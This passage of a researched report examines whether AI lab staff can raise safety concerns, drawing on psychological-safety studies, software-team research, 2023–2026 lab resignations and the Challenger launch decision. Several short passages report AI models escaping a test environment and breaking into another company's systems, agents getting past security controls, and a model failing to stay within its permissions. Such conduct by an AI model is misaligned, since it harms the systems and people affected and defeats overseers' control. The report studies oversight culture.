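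| People who feel safe tend to speak up somewhat more | Well supported | Eight pooled samples give a correlation of about 0.3, and same-source bias was not detectable for the wider group of behaviours |
| Feeling safe causes people to hold back less | Suggestive | Safety predicted later silence over six months, but some other change could have affected both |
| Leaders can make people feel safer | Suggestive | A randomised study of goals found a large effect, but such studies are few |
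| Safety without accountability lowers output | Suggestive | The retail chain and the New York schools point this way, with narrow measures of output |
| Safe teams agree more readily to break rules | Suggestive | One study of students in a low-stakes task |
| Output falls once a team feels very safe | Unsupported | The reported downturns involve very few people, and most of the fitted curves bend the wrong way |
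| High safety with high accountability is the best combination | Unsupported | The schools did best with lower safety, and the other test mostly failed |
| Raising psychological safety will bring out speculative risk concerns | Unsupported | The studies measured suggestions, silence, learning or output, and none singled out warnings about harm that nobody can yet demonstrate |

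## Checking whether the findings hold in software and research teams

Software engineers and academic researchers have more in common with AI lab staff than nurses, schoolteachers or furniture makers do, but the research on them is weaker. Most of it examines how well teams work rather than whether anyone warns of danger, and in the best-known study, a company studied itself.

### Google's 180 teams

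Google's Project Aristotle studied what makes a team effective. According to Google's *Understand team effectiveness* (2015), researchers worked with executives to pick 180 teams, 115 in engineering and 65 in sales. The teams had between three and 50 members, with a median of nine, and included both high and low performers. The researchers interviewed leaders and drew on more than 250 items from existing staff surveys. They ran over 35 statistical models on hundreds of variables to find factors that predicted several measures of effectiveness in different kinds of team.

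Psychological safety ranked first, ahead of dependability, clear structure, meaningful work and a sense of impact. Team size, seniority, workload and sitting in the same office were not significantly linked to effectiveness.

The researchers considered judging teams by lines of code or bugs fixed, but more code isn't always better, and a team that fixes many bugs may have created many. They instead used ratings by executives, team leaders and members, plus sales against a quarterly quota. Engineering teams have no sales quota, so the results for 115 of the 180 teams are based only on opinion. The executives' ratings at least avoid same-source bias, but a team may also feel safe because executives think well of it.

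Google reports that executives rated people on teams with a stronger culture as effective twice as often. That could mean 80% against 40%, or 10% against 5%. Outsiders can't tell which, because the account gives no effect sizes and cites no peer-reviewed paper on the study. If executives chose teams mainly from the two extremes, the link would look stronger than it is among ordinary teams. Some factors may also have passed by chance. If 250 survey items have no relation to the outcome, about 12 or 13 should still pass the usual 5% threshold. Requiring a factor to predict several measures reduces this risk, but less so if the measures tend to agree.

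Google cautions that factors such as team size may still matter elsewhere. Likewise, the factors that did matter at Google may not matter elsewhere. One of the survey items, "I feel safe expressing divergent opinions to the team", comes close to measuring whether people speak up, but none of the four measures of effectiveness counted problems raised or hazards reported. Project Aristotle makes it more plausible that Edmondson's idea applies to engineers at a technology company, but it provides no evidence about whether they speak up about danger.

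### What 112 software studies looked at

*Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) is a mapping study of 112 studies published between 2006 and June 2026, selected from a search of five databases. It sorts the studies by subject but does not pool their results. A study can appear in several rows of the table.

| Subject | Studies |
|---|---|
| Productivity | 67 |
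| Collaboration | 53 |
| Communication | 41 |
| Satisfaction | 34 |
| Innovation | 33 |
| Software quality | 25 |
| Decision-making | 17 |
| Workload, pressure and scarce resources as barriers | 11 |

There is the least research on how teams reach decisions and how they behave under pressure, the topics a lab most needs to understand. The counts also show only what researchers examined, so all sixty-seven studies of productivity could have found small effects.

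The counts in Manzoor and colleagues' review are approximate. Their search accepted "human factors" as an alternative to psychological safety, so a study of trust or personality could qualify. They also give two figures for the number of studies on barriers to psychological safety (63 and 89) and two for the number on ways to improve it (44 and 88). All 112 studies passed their quality check, which asked whether a study described its methods clearly and supported its findings with evidence. A single survey can pass that check without showing cause and effect.

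Their list of gaps is more useful than the totals. Much of the work is qualitative, conceptual or about single cases, few studies follow teams over time, and researchers don't share a standard measure. The lack of long-running studies is odd, because many software teams work in short agile cycles, often with a review at the end of each. A researcher could survey a team on a two-week cycle 26 times a year and see whether psychological safety rises before or after problems start to surface. Tkalich and colleagues did examine what happened when software teams moved to remote work. However, *Psychological Safety Framework in Pull-based Open Source Projects* (Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi, 2025) reports from that study only that psychological safety remains important when people work together online, not whether it rose or fell.

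Sesari and colleagues also summarise other studies that bear on speaking up. Lenberg and Feldt surveyed 217 people in 38 development teams at five organisations and found that both psychological safety and clear team norms predicted how people rated their own performance and job satisfaction. The link is probably inflated because the same people supplied both sets of ratings. Alami and colleagues interviewed 20 practitioners, surveyed 423, and found that members of psychologically safe agile teams speak up about quality problems and admit their own quality mistakes. In a lab, these would include many concrete errors.

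Sanchez-Gordon and colleagues found that psychological safety among software professionals was more strongly associated with less silence than with more speaking up. Sherf and colleagues found the same in pooled data on employees, as did Ahn and Kim among Korean nurses. A lab can reasonably expect this pattern among its own engineers because it recurs in such different workforces, though all three results rely mainly on self-reports.

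### Code review as a substitute for asking

Software teams leave a written record of their disagreements. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, someone who wants to change a project submits a pull request, and others comment on the change before accepting or rejecting it. If a lab could tell from these comments how safe people feel, it could measure psychological safety without a survey.

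Sesari and colleagues tried this with 60,685 pull requests from 26 popular open-source projects. They gave each request one point for each of nine signs of healthy discussion, such as a reply from the contributor, a comment from a reviewer or a direct mention of another person. They also emailed about 5,300 contributors and received 57 usable answers, a response rate of about 1%. (They discarded one reply because it stated that it came from the perspective of an AI agent.)

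People who reported more of these nine kinds of interaction also rated their project as safer, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.64. The strongest correlation was with having enough discussion to understand feedback and decisions. But the scores the researchers calculated from the actual comments didn't match the safety ratings. Across the 14 projects with both figures, the correlation was −0.18, indistinguishable from zero.

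Sesari and colleagues rightly do not conclude that the two are unrelated. With 14 projects, a correlation must reach about 0.54 to be statistically significant. Some projects had a single respondent, and five had the maximum average rating. Giving more weight to the signs that mattered most in the survey hardly changed the scores.

A more basic problem with such an index is that it measures how much people talk. An angry argument among six people can score close to the maximum, while a small correction that a reviewer accepts without comment scores zero. At least a quarter of the pull requests scored zero, and some of those may have been the easiest exchanges. If a lab built a dashboard from its code-review comments, staff who knew about it could raise their team's score by chatting.

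### Objecting to the work itself

Most software concerns are about faults that everybody would like to fix. *It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) covers a harder kind, engineers' ethical concerns about software they had to work on. The researchers surveyed 115 people in 2022, who had a mean of 17 years' coding experience, and interviewed 21 of them. Respondents decided for themselves what counted as ethical. The most common subjects were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

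What happened to a concern depended partly on how much of the organisation's purpose it called into question. The examples in the last column of the table below are invented.

| What the concern questions | Case from Widder and colleagues | Similar concern in an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | An engineer reported a problem in simulations of construction cranes | A script counts refused answers as correct ones |
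| A feature | A manager wanted a workplace app to track people's location, though most had it on their own phones | A manager wants to switch off monitoring for the largest customers |
| A product | A consultancy's client wanted a model to find people likely to take on unsustainable debt | A new model is too dangerous to release |
| The organisation's purpose | An engineer objected to the payday lending that his company lived on | The company should not build more capable models |

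The crane engineer got an enthusiastic hearing. Several high-profile crane accidents had put everyone on edge, and a big investigation traced the problem to a data entry error. The engineer at the payday lender thought objecting would amount to asking the founders to shut down the business. "It's not really a concern you can raise," he said. He thought objecting would be futile, and he was probably right. He didn't describe a fear of punishment, so a kinder manager would have made little difference.

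Some people proposed technical fixes, some bargained within their organisation's incentives, and some resigned in protest. Financial insecurity, visa dependence, workplace culture and the organisation's incentives limited what they could achieve. Visa dependence is easy to overlook in a lab that recruits internationally, because a researcher who could find another job within a week may still lose the right to stay in the country. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need more power, including collective power, to resolve concerns, and not just help spotting them.

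The study can't show how common any of this is. The researchers recruited through Twitter, message boards, Stack Overflow's blog and a developer meetup, asking for people who had had ethical concerns. Those with a story to tell had more reason to answer, and the sample leaves out people who never recognised a concern.

Many developers may not recognise the ethical problems in their work. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they have some authority to intervene for ethical reasons but often don't realise how many ethical decisions they make. Recognising a problem is the first of the five steps to a remedy, and feeling safe does little to help with it. Recognition may also vary between groups. In a survey of 217 software practitioners, *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) found that women, disabled people and members of racial minorities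 reported ethical concerns more often than others and felt more empowered to address them, though practitioners as a whole often lacked support.

A larger survey suggests that people often recognise a concern and carry on. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 developers had felt regret about the social impact of a project at their current company, and that most engineers would ignore the problem if their work put them in a compromising position. But regret can come long after a project ends, so it doesn't prove that these developers hid a doubt at the time, and what people say they would do is a poor guide to what they do.

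### Research groups and the supervisor's power

Many researchers in AI labs trained in university groups, where speaking up also carries risks. *Psychological Safety*, a lesson for research software managers, lists three fears. Researchers may worry that a rival group will exploit an admission that a method isn't working, or publish the result first. They may expect colleagues to think them incompetent for asking a question. And they may hesitate to contradict the principal investigator, who heads the group and controls funding, authorship and references.

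These fears are plausible, but the lesson cites no evidence for them. It also places Edmondson's 51 teams in a hospital, but they worked for a furniture maker. The discussion below is therefore based on reasoning about how such groups probably work.

A principal investigator has unusually concentrated power. A doctoral student may depend on one person for her salary, her place on the paper and the recommendation letter for her next job, whereas a nurse who offends a surgeon can usually still get a reference from a nurse manager. A company usually divides these powers among more people, but a research lead who decides who gets computing time and whose name goes on a paper may hold most of them.

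Staying silent about a failing method differs from the other silences because the researcher would be reporting on herself. Suppose she has built a test for whether a model is concealing its abilities and discovers that it stops working on long conversations. She may be the only person who knows, and she has the most to lose if others find out. By then the launch team may be relying on her test. This silence has little to do with the authority gradient, so training junior staff to challenge senior staff wouldn't end it, but giving a colleague the job of trying to break the test might.

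### Where the settings differ

The best evidence on speaking up comes from hospitals and cockpits, but software teams have the staff most similar to those on AI research teams. The table compares the work in these three settings with the release of a frontier model. The entries are judgements, and nobody has measured the four settings side by side.

| | Hospital | Cockpit | Ordinary software | Frontier model release |
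|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of feedback | Minutes for a wrong drug, days for an infection | Seconds to minutes | Minutes for a failed test, months for a bad design | Hours for a broken evaluation, perhaps years for a hidden tendency |
| Visibility of harm | The patient is in the room | The crew share the danger | Users are far away | Harm may be scattered, or may not have happened yet |
| Agreed standards | Dose limits and protocols | Checklists and operating limits | Specifications for function, few for social effects | Few, and companies largely write their own |
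| Reversibility | Staff can't take back an injected drug | A crew can abandon a landing but not undo a crash | Engineers can usually undo an update, but can't recall leaked data | A company can withdraw a model it hosts, but not one that others have downloaded |

Slow feedback makes it hard for people who give good warnings to earn a reputation for it. The investigation soon vindicated the crane engineer. But a researcher who correctly warns that each of five releases has a one in 20 chance of causing serious harm will most likely seem to have raised five false alarms, because the chance that all five pass without incident is 0.95⁵, or 77%. Hospital studies provide little evidence about this problem, because the actions staged in them were always mistakes.

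Findings that depend on relationships between people should carry over best to software and research teams. Engineers, nurses and office workers all seem to speak up less when they feel unsafe doing so, and this doesn't depend on the kind of harm. Differences between teams in one organisation should also carry over, as should the tendency of senior people to miss hints, since a distracted research lead is no better than an obstetrician at interpreting them.

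Findings that depend on an agreed right answer should carry over to concrete errors in AI research. A colleague can check for test data that leaked into training, or a monitor that has stopped working, against a standard much as a nurse checks a drug label, so practice at challenging such errors could help. Even for these errors, the percentages from the simulations won't carry over, because they varied with the script.

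One advantage labs have over hospitals is more time to decide whether to speak up. A nurse watching a doctor prepare an injection has seconds to decide. An evaluator usually has hours or days, so she can consult a colleague before she challenges anyone, as Rank and Jacobson's nurses could.

The habit of releasing software early and fixing it later deserves the most suspicion. It makes sense when engineers can undo an update within minutes, because a concern raised a day late is still nearly as useful as one raised on time. But once a company lets people download a model, a late concern can no longer stop the release.

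## What is known about hierarchy and launch pressure in AI labs

OpenAI calls releasing software early and fixing it later "iterative deployment." David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI publishes with each major launch, resigned in October 2026 because he thought the company's culture was too careless for the models it was building. In an essay for *The Atlantic*, which Mint's *No place to grow artificial minds* quotes, he said he was "joining a parade of former colleagues" who found the current path unacceptable.

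Most of what outsiders know about speaking up in frontier labs comes from people who resigned in protest, employees who talk to journalists anonymously, and company spokespeople. None of these groups is a random sample of staff, and no independent researcher appears to have published a study of whether employees inside such a lab feel able to raise concerns. The available accounts are more reliable as descriptions of working conditions than as opinions of the company, because critics and admirers of the same company tend to describe similar conditions.

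### Little bureaucracy, a lot of prestige

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025 after a year there, praised the company in a blog post. According to Inc. Russia, he wrote that anyone's good idea could quickly win support, and that leaders rose by having ideas and carrying them out rather than by playing politics.

An authority gradient is a gap in status, so it can exist even in a lab with little formal hierarchy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, reported that competition for scarce researchers had driven pay packages for the most elite into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An evaluator two years out of university may have the same formal freedom to object as one of these researchers, but she can see that only their objection would change the plan. A company that promotes people for their ideas also rewards suggestions, but not necessarily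 warnings. Chamberlin and colleagues found that people who gave more warnings tended to have worse performance.

Mako's *לא ישנו 7 שבועות* (roughly, "We didn't sleep for seven weeks") adds details from the same post. OpenAI grew from 1,000 to 3,000 employees in a year, so by the end at least two-thirds of its staff had been there for less than twelve months. Nearly everything happened on Slack, a workplace chat program, and French-Owen received about ten emails in his time there. Chat lets junior staff write to people whose meetings they would never attend, and it leaves a record. But a warning in a busy channel is easy to miss, and each person who reads it may assume someone else will deal with it.

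### Computing power, shares and the next job

OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which was researching how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. *Fortune* later reported that the team never got it. Whoever allocates computing power also decides which safety concerns can be tested. A manager who asks for data about a concern, then gives the computing power needed to get it to the next launch, has ended the discussion, perhaps without realizing it.

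Much of the pay comes as shares that vest, or become the employee's property, over several years. For example, an engineer with $4 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years would forfeit $3 million if she lost her job after one year. If raising an objection carried a 2% chance of losing her job, her expected loss would be $60,000 (0.02 × $3 million). A star researcher with the same shares, who could get a rival to replace nine-tenths of what she forfeited, would have an expected loss of only $6,000. These figures are invented, but they show why the people who speak most freely may not be representative of everyone else.

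OpenAI once required departing employees to sign lifetime agreements not to criticise the company if they wanted to keep their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a member of its governance team who quit in April 2024, refused to sign and told Kelsey Piper of Vox about the requirement. OpenAI dropped it after the outcry.

Shares also give everybody a financial stake in the schedule. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public, according to a *New York Times* article that The Irish Times republished. Anyone who asked for a month's delay then was also asking her colleagues to risk money. A disaster would arguably cost them far more, but people can't predict when one would happen, as they can with a delay.

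Someone who loses a job at an AI lab has few other labs to join. French-Owen saw a race between three companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and some respondents to the Movchan survey feared an industry blacklist. Well-known researchers seem to move easily enough. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, went to Anthropic in 2024, and Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI. Nobody has studied whether a little-known engineer with a reputation for delaying launches would be as welcome.

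### Reorganisations and sprints

Gizmodo describes high turnover among the leaders of OpenAI's safety work. It reports, while acknowledging that its account may miss some details, that OpenAI dissolved the superalignment team in May 2024 and disbanded an apparent successor, the Mission Alignment team, in February 2026. A company can have good reasons to do this, such as moving safety staff closer to the people who train the models. But Edmondson found that psychological safety is largely specific to particular teams, so members of a dissolved team have to build it again with new colleagues. Staff elsewhere in the company also lose the people they knew to approach with a concern.

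French-Owen's account of building Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, gives some idea of launch pressure. He says about eight senior engineers, four researchers, two designers, two marketing people and a product manager built and launched it in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, got up with a new baby at 5:30, returned to the office at 7, and worked weekends too. His list of the team doesn't include a safety role, although other people may well have tested the product. He remembers the launch as magical. On a team like that, a person with a doubt may not fear her boss but still hate to ask sixteen exhausted colleagues for another two weeks.

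Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches in three and a half years, an average of one every three and a half months. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". At that pace, work on the next report starts soon after the last one comes out, which leaves little time to discuss what went wrong.

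### Departures from 2023 to 2025

The most senior person known to have raised a concern about OpenAI's leadership was its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarises a 2025 *Atlantic* article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. In 2023 Sutskever told three board members that he didn't think the chief executive, Sam Altman, should have "the finger on the button" for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The board had already learned of a breach of the company's internal release review protocols, which were run by its Deployment Safety Board. The company's board removed Altman, but the company soon rehired him.

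This account is second-hand, and the board had other complaints about Altman. Still, Sutskever completed four of the five steps from a problem to a remedy. The board was the only body that outranked the chief executive, and it heard him and acted, but its action didn't last. An ordinary engineer who watched this could reasonably conclude that speaking up about the leadership was futile.

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the superalignment team together, both left in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported Leike's public explanation that safety culture and processes had taken second place to products. By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departures, including Schulman's. Miles Brundage, who led work on OpenAI's readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October, according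 to *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024).

TheWrap's *AI Employees Should Have a 'Right To Warn' About Looming Trouble* attributes the departures to unease that the company, as it then worked, might overlook future dangers. This fits the departing employees' own words better than the speculation at the time that they had seen an alarming secret breakthrough. Concerns about speculative risks like these are difficult to report because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who disclose lawbreaking.

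French-Owen disagrees with the critics. According to Mako, he said the biggest myth about OpenAI was that it didn't take safety seriously. He said its staff focused less on theoretical threats to humanity than on practical problems such as hate speech, political bias, self-harm and help with making weapons, though some researchers did work on the long term. He had spent a year there, working on a product rather than in safety. His account and Leike's can both be accurate, because a company may deal conscientiously with harms it can already see but give much less time to harms nobody can demonstrate yet, and the people hired to think about the second kind would be the ones to leave.

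### The group chat goes public

The departures of early 2026 also included Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and left in February. According to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". He didn't say which actions he meant, so his letter doesn't show whether he had raised a particular problem or what became of it. Tech Brew (2026) reported that Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same week over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. The reasons she gave in *The New York Times* concerned how the company makes money.

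In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Anthropic disclosed something similar about its own models around the same time. Employees at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to nine people who spoke to *The New York Times*, and many agreed the industry was building AI too fast.

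Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He posted on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, not fake.

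The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reports a pretraining researcher's view of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood the risks and felt compelled to race anyway. If he is right, the process of dealing with a safety risk would often fail at OpenAI because staff don't notice the risk, and at Anthropic because they don't act on it. He is one observer, and his work on pretraining would have shown him only part of each company.

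Coxon's former colleagues' reaction is some of the best evidence about voice in a lab. One Anthropic employee wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another approved of Coxon taking the chat public. So people had been sharing the worry for some time, but largely with each other, which counts as voice only if one of them can act on it.

Some of them then did tell executives. Six people told *The New York Times* that staff were urging their leaders to pause development. Others spoke publicly under their own names, including the safety researcher Julie Steele at OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch at Google DeepMind. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe. The Financial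 Express later attributed the estimate to Anthropic, but it was Hubinger's own. According to Curi, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Even if all of them had worked at OpenAI, they would have made up only about a third of its 2025 headcount. Signing with a thousand others is also much less risky for each person than speaking alone.

On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a sign that the company would tolerate only limited dissent. OpenAI said that the three had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. If that is accurate, it is a serious reason, because labs do have secrets that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Colleagues mostly can't check which account is right. Whatever the three did, an evaluator who used to show worrying results to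 a friend on another team may now hesitate to do so.

Robinson's essay appeared that month. He wanted labs to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he thought he should have stayed and fought for that change, but found it nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. He had helped draft the company's framework for handling dangerous capabilities, and he describes futility rather than fear. OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring.

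*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could still solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and people who knew what releasing these models would involve feared that executives would put profit first.

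Two dozen sources can show that there is a debate, but not how many people are on each side. OpenAI alone had about 3,000 employees in 2025. If only 5% of them had shared this view, those 150 people would have been more than enough for an article like this one, and it might have read much the same if half had shared it.

Mills also described a debate about keeping the strongest models inside the companies permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Keeping models internal would also make it harder for staff to object. Staff know roughly when a decision about a public release will come, but a company can gradually start using a model internally, with no launch date and perhaps no meeting where anyone would ask for doubts.

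### Whether staff are afraid or executives agree and carry on

Some of this record suggests fear. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, told *The New York Times* that for a long time people had been "very scared" of seeming too alarmist. Milliken and colleagues also heard most often about fear of being labeled, rather than of being fired. Leahy campaigns on the issue, but the group chats support his account, since people seem to have said things there that they didn't yet say openly. The anonymity of the press sources is weaker evidence of fear, because an employee who talks to a reporter about unreleased models is probably breaking a confidentiality agreement and would want to stay anonymous even if she had told her boss the same thing.

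The other explanation is that staff speak up, executives agree with them, and little changes. Hubinger kept his job after he wrote that his employer had no plan. The blogger paddo reported in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must improve its models more slowly. Altman quickly agreed, and two people who attended an OpenAI staff meeting that week said he was willing to slow down alongside rival labs.

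A chief executive who agrees to slow down only if rivals do has committed to little. Suppose that each of two labs gets 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race, and that a lab that slows down alone gets 0. If a lab that races alone gets 2, slowing together is better for both, and each lab only needs to be confident that the other will slow down. If it gets 4, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, and only a binding agreement would stop them. A chief executive could sincerely make the offer in either case, so staff can't tell from it which case they are in. The companies also worried that an agreement among themselves could break competition law, according to two people who spoke to *The New York Times*. An employee may therefore convince her chief executive that slowing down is right and still see no change.

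The two explanations probably apply to different people. Those who speak publicly are mostly researchers whom rival labs would readily hire, so they face a small risk. There is very little on record from junior evaluators, data engineers, or staff whose visas depend on their jobs.

Willingness to speak up may also depend on the subject. Inside a lab, it may be easier to write that AI could kill everyone than to say that a safety test was too short. At Anthropic, the first is close to the official view, while the second criticises a colleague's work. Nearly all the public accounts concern the direction of the industry, so they don't show whether people raise faults in a particular evaluation before a launch. Many employees could sign a petition while an evaluator at the same lab is afraid to say that the pass mark was changed.

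In August 2026, according to Axios, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported a further pause in training. Days later, Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its permissions in internal tests. These expensive decisions are evidence against the claim that launch pressure always wins. The table lists them with other changes made in 2026 and covers whether staff played a part in each.

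| What changed | Sign of staff influence | Other explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group | Some researchers had openly criticised the group | Political backlash against AI was growing |
| OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California | Employees say they helped push the company towards regulation | OpenAI credits what it sees in its own technology |
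| Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace | Staff had urged a pause that week | Models had already broken out of tests in the summer |
| OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations | Not known | Models had broken into real systems |
| OpenAI paused training | Not known | Its agents had got past security controls |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Not known | The model did badly in internal tests |
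| Anthropic delayed pretraining of a recent model | Not known | The company wanted time for more security |

Staff influence is easiest to see where the companies changed what they said or lobbied for. Changes in what they did with a model usually followed an incident or a test result. This fits the difference between concrete errors and speculative risks, since a failed test can stop a release that months of argument could not. But somebody has to report the result honestly, and often somebody has to insist that it matters when others want to explain it away. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether anyone had to insist in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, or whether the scores were so bad that no one needed to.

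## Deciding when an unproven worry should be raised

A bad test result can stop a release, but people often start to worry before anybody has a test for the problem. A colleague can quickly confirm a concrete error, but when a researcher has a speculative concern about a risk, her colleague may read the same test transcripts and see nothing odd, and neither can prove the other wrong. She has to decide whether she has anything to report before she asks whether speaking up is safe or useful.

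### What makes a worry feel reportable

Dixon-Woods, Aveling and colleagues (2022), in *What counts as a voiceable concern in decisions about speaking out*, interviewed 165 staff at three hospitals in two countries about how they decide whether to raise a concern. They call a concern voiceable when a person recognises it both as a concern and as one they could or should raise. One interviewee watched a doctor insert a chest drain in a patient who seemed to be in excruciating pain, and wondered whether the doctor was doing it wrong. The interviewee had never inserted one and said nothing, because "it's really not my expertise". The interviewee mentioned neither fear of punishment nor a belief that speaking up would be useless, so a survey limited to those two causes would miss this reason for staying silent.

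Four things influenced whether staff treated a problem as something they could raise: how certain they were, whether the problem lay in a system or in somebody's conduct, how forgivable it seemed, and how normal it had become where they worked. The AI examples below are invented.

Interviewees hesitated little to speak up when a patient was in immediate danger. They found it much harder to judge a series of small mishaps that looked bad only when taken together, or a hazard that hadn't hurt anyone yet. One interviewee reported a near miss of this second kind, a lab result that arrived two days late. The result was normal, but an abnormal one would have been just as late. An evaluator could reason the same way about monitoring alerts that arrive two days late in a quiet week.

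Staff generally found system problems, such as faulty IT, easier to raise because nobody had to take the blame. Suppose a lab reports the best of five runs on a test for dangerous capabilities. An evaluator is more likely to say "the pipeline keeps only the best run" than "Tom keeps rerunning it until it passes", but if Tom is the cause, changing the pipeline may not stop him.

People also kept quiet out of forgiveness. One interviewee knew that a trainee had done a procedure incorrectly and that nobody had reported it, because he was still learning and the patient came to no harm. In a lab, colleagues may be kind enough to forgive an engineer who skipped a safety check at two in the morning in launch week, but someone still needs to run the check.

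Normalisation meant that staff stopped seeing a problem because it was always there. A clinician who had moved hospitals noticed that his new one had looser rules for obtaining blood for transfusion, but said that after a while "you just accept" it. Similarly, an evaluator who joins an AI lab may be startled that every model ships with a few unexplained failures on safety tests, but by her third launch she may be copying them into a list of known issues.

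Dixon-Woods and colleagues interviewed volunteers invited by their heads of department, and collected too little information about job roles to compare one role with another. Interviews may also exaggerate how much people deliberate. The four influences are therefore a good list of things to look for, but the study can't show how often each one keeps someone from speaking up. The researchers recommend that staff discuss and agree on what counts as a concern, because written criteria alone can't settle borderline cases.

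### Challenger and the demand for proof

The best-known term for normalisation, "normalisation of deviance", comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, engineers found after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, that hot gas had got past one of these seals. Vaughan concluded that flights continued because the damage, though known to everyone, had not yet caused a disaster, and people came to treat it as a normal part of flying.

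A run of successes is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each flight had a one in 25 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would be 0.96²⁴, or about 38%. Formal safeguards can also weaken. In July 1985 NASA's booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, made the seal problem a constraint on launching, then waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the senior officials responsible for the launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

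On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's boosters, held a teleconference with NASA. The forecast was for a freezing night at the launch site, and the engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any earlier flight. Someone on the call asked one of them, Roger Boisjoly, to quantify his concern. He said he couldn't, and that he and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back. He needed that data to give a number, and nobody had enabled him to finish the work.

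The evidence was mixed. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F, although Boisjoly argued that the colder flight showed much worse signs of leakage. George Hardy of NASA said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Its managers discussed tests in which seals had worked even with large pieces cut out of them. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they saw that nobody was listening. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly later wrote that he felt "further argument was fruitless".

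A senior manager then told Bob Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his recommendation, and Challenger broke apart the next day, killing all seven people aboard. Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to show that it wasn't, and "couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work."

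No shuttle had flown in such cold, so the evidence did not show whether the seals would hold or fail. That could justify a delay if the seals had to be proven safe, or a launch if they had to be proven unsafe. A lab that asks its staff to prove a model dangerous will usually find that they can't and release it, so it matters a great deal who bears the burden of proof in a release meeting.

Mulloy told the Commission that he always probed the basis of his contractors' advice, which is reasonable for a manager. But Thiokol faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed the launch, and its $800 million contract was up for renewal. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer, still regrets that when the call resumed he didn't tell NASA, "There's a dissenting view here." The officials on the call heard that Thiokol had changed its mind, and those with the final say never heard about the argument.

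### Columbia and the pictures nobody took

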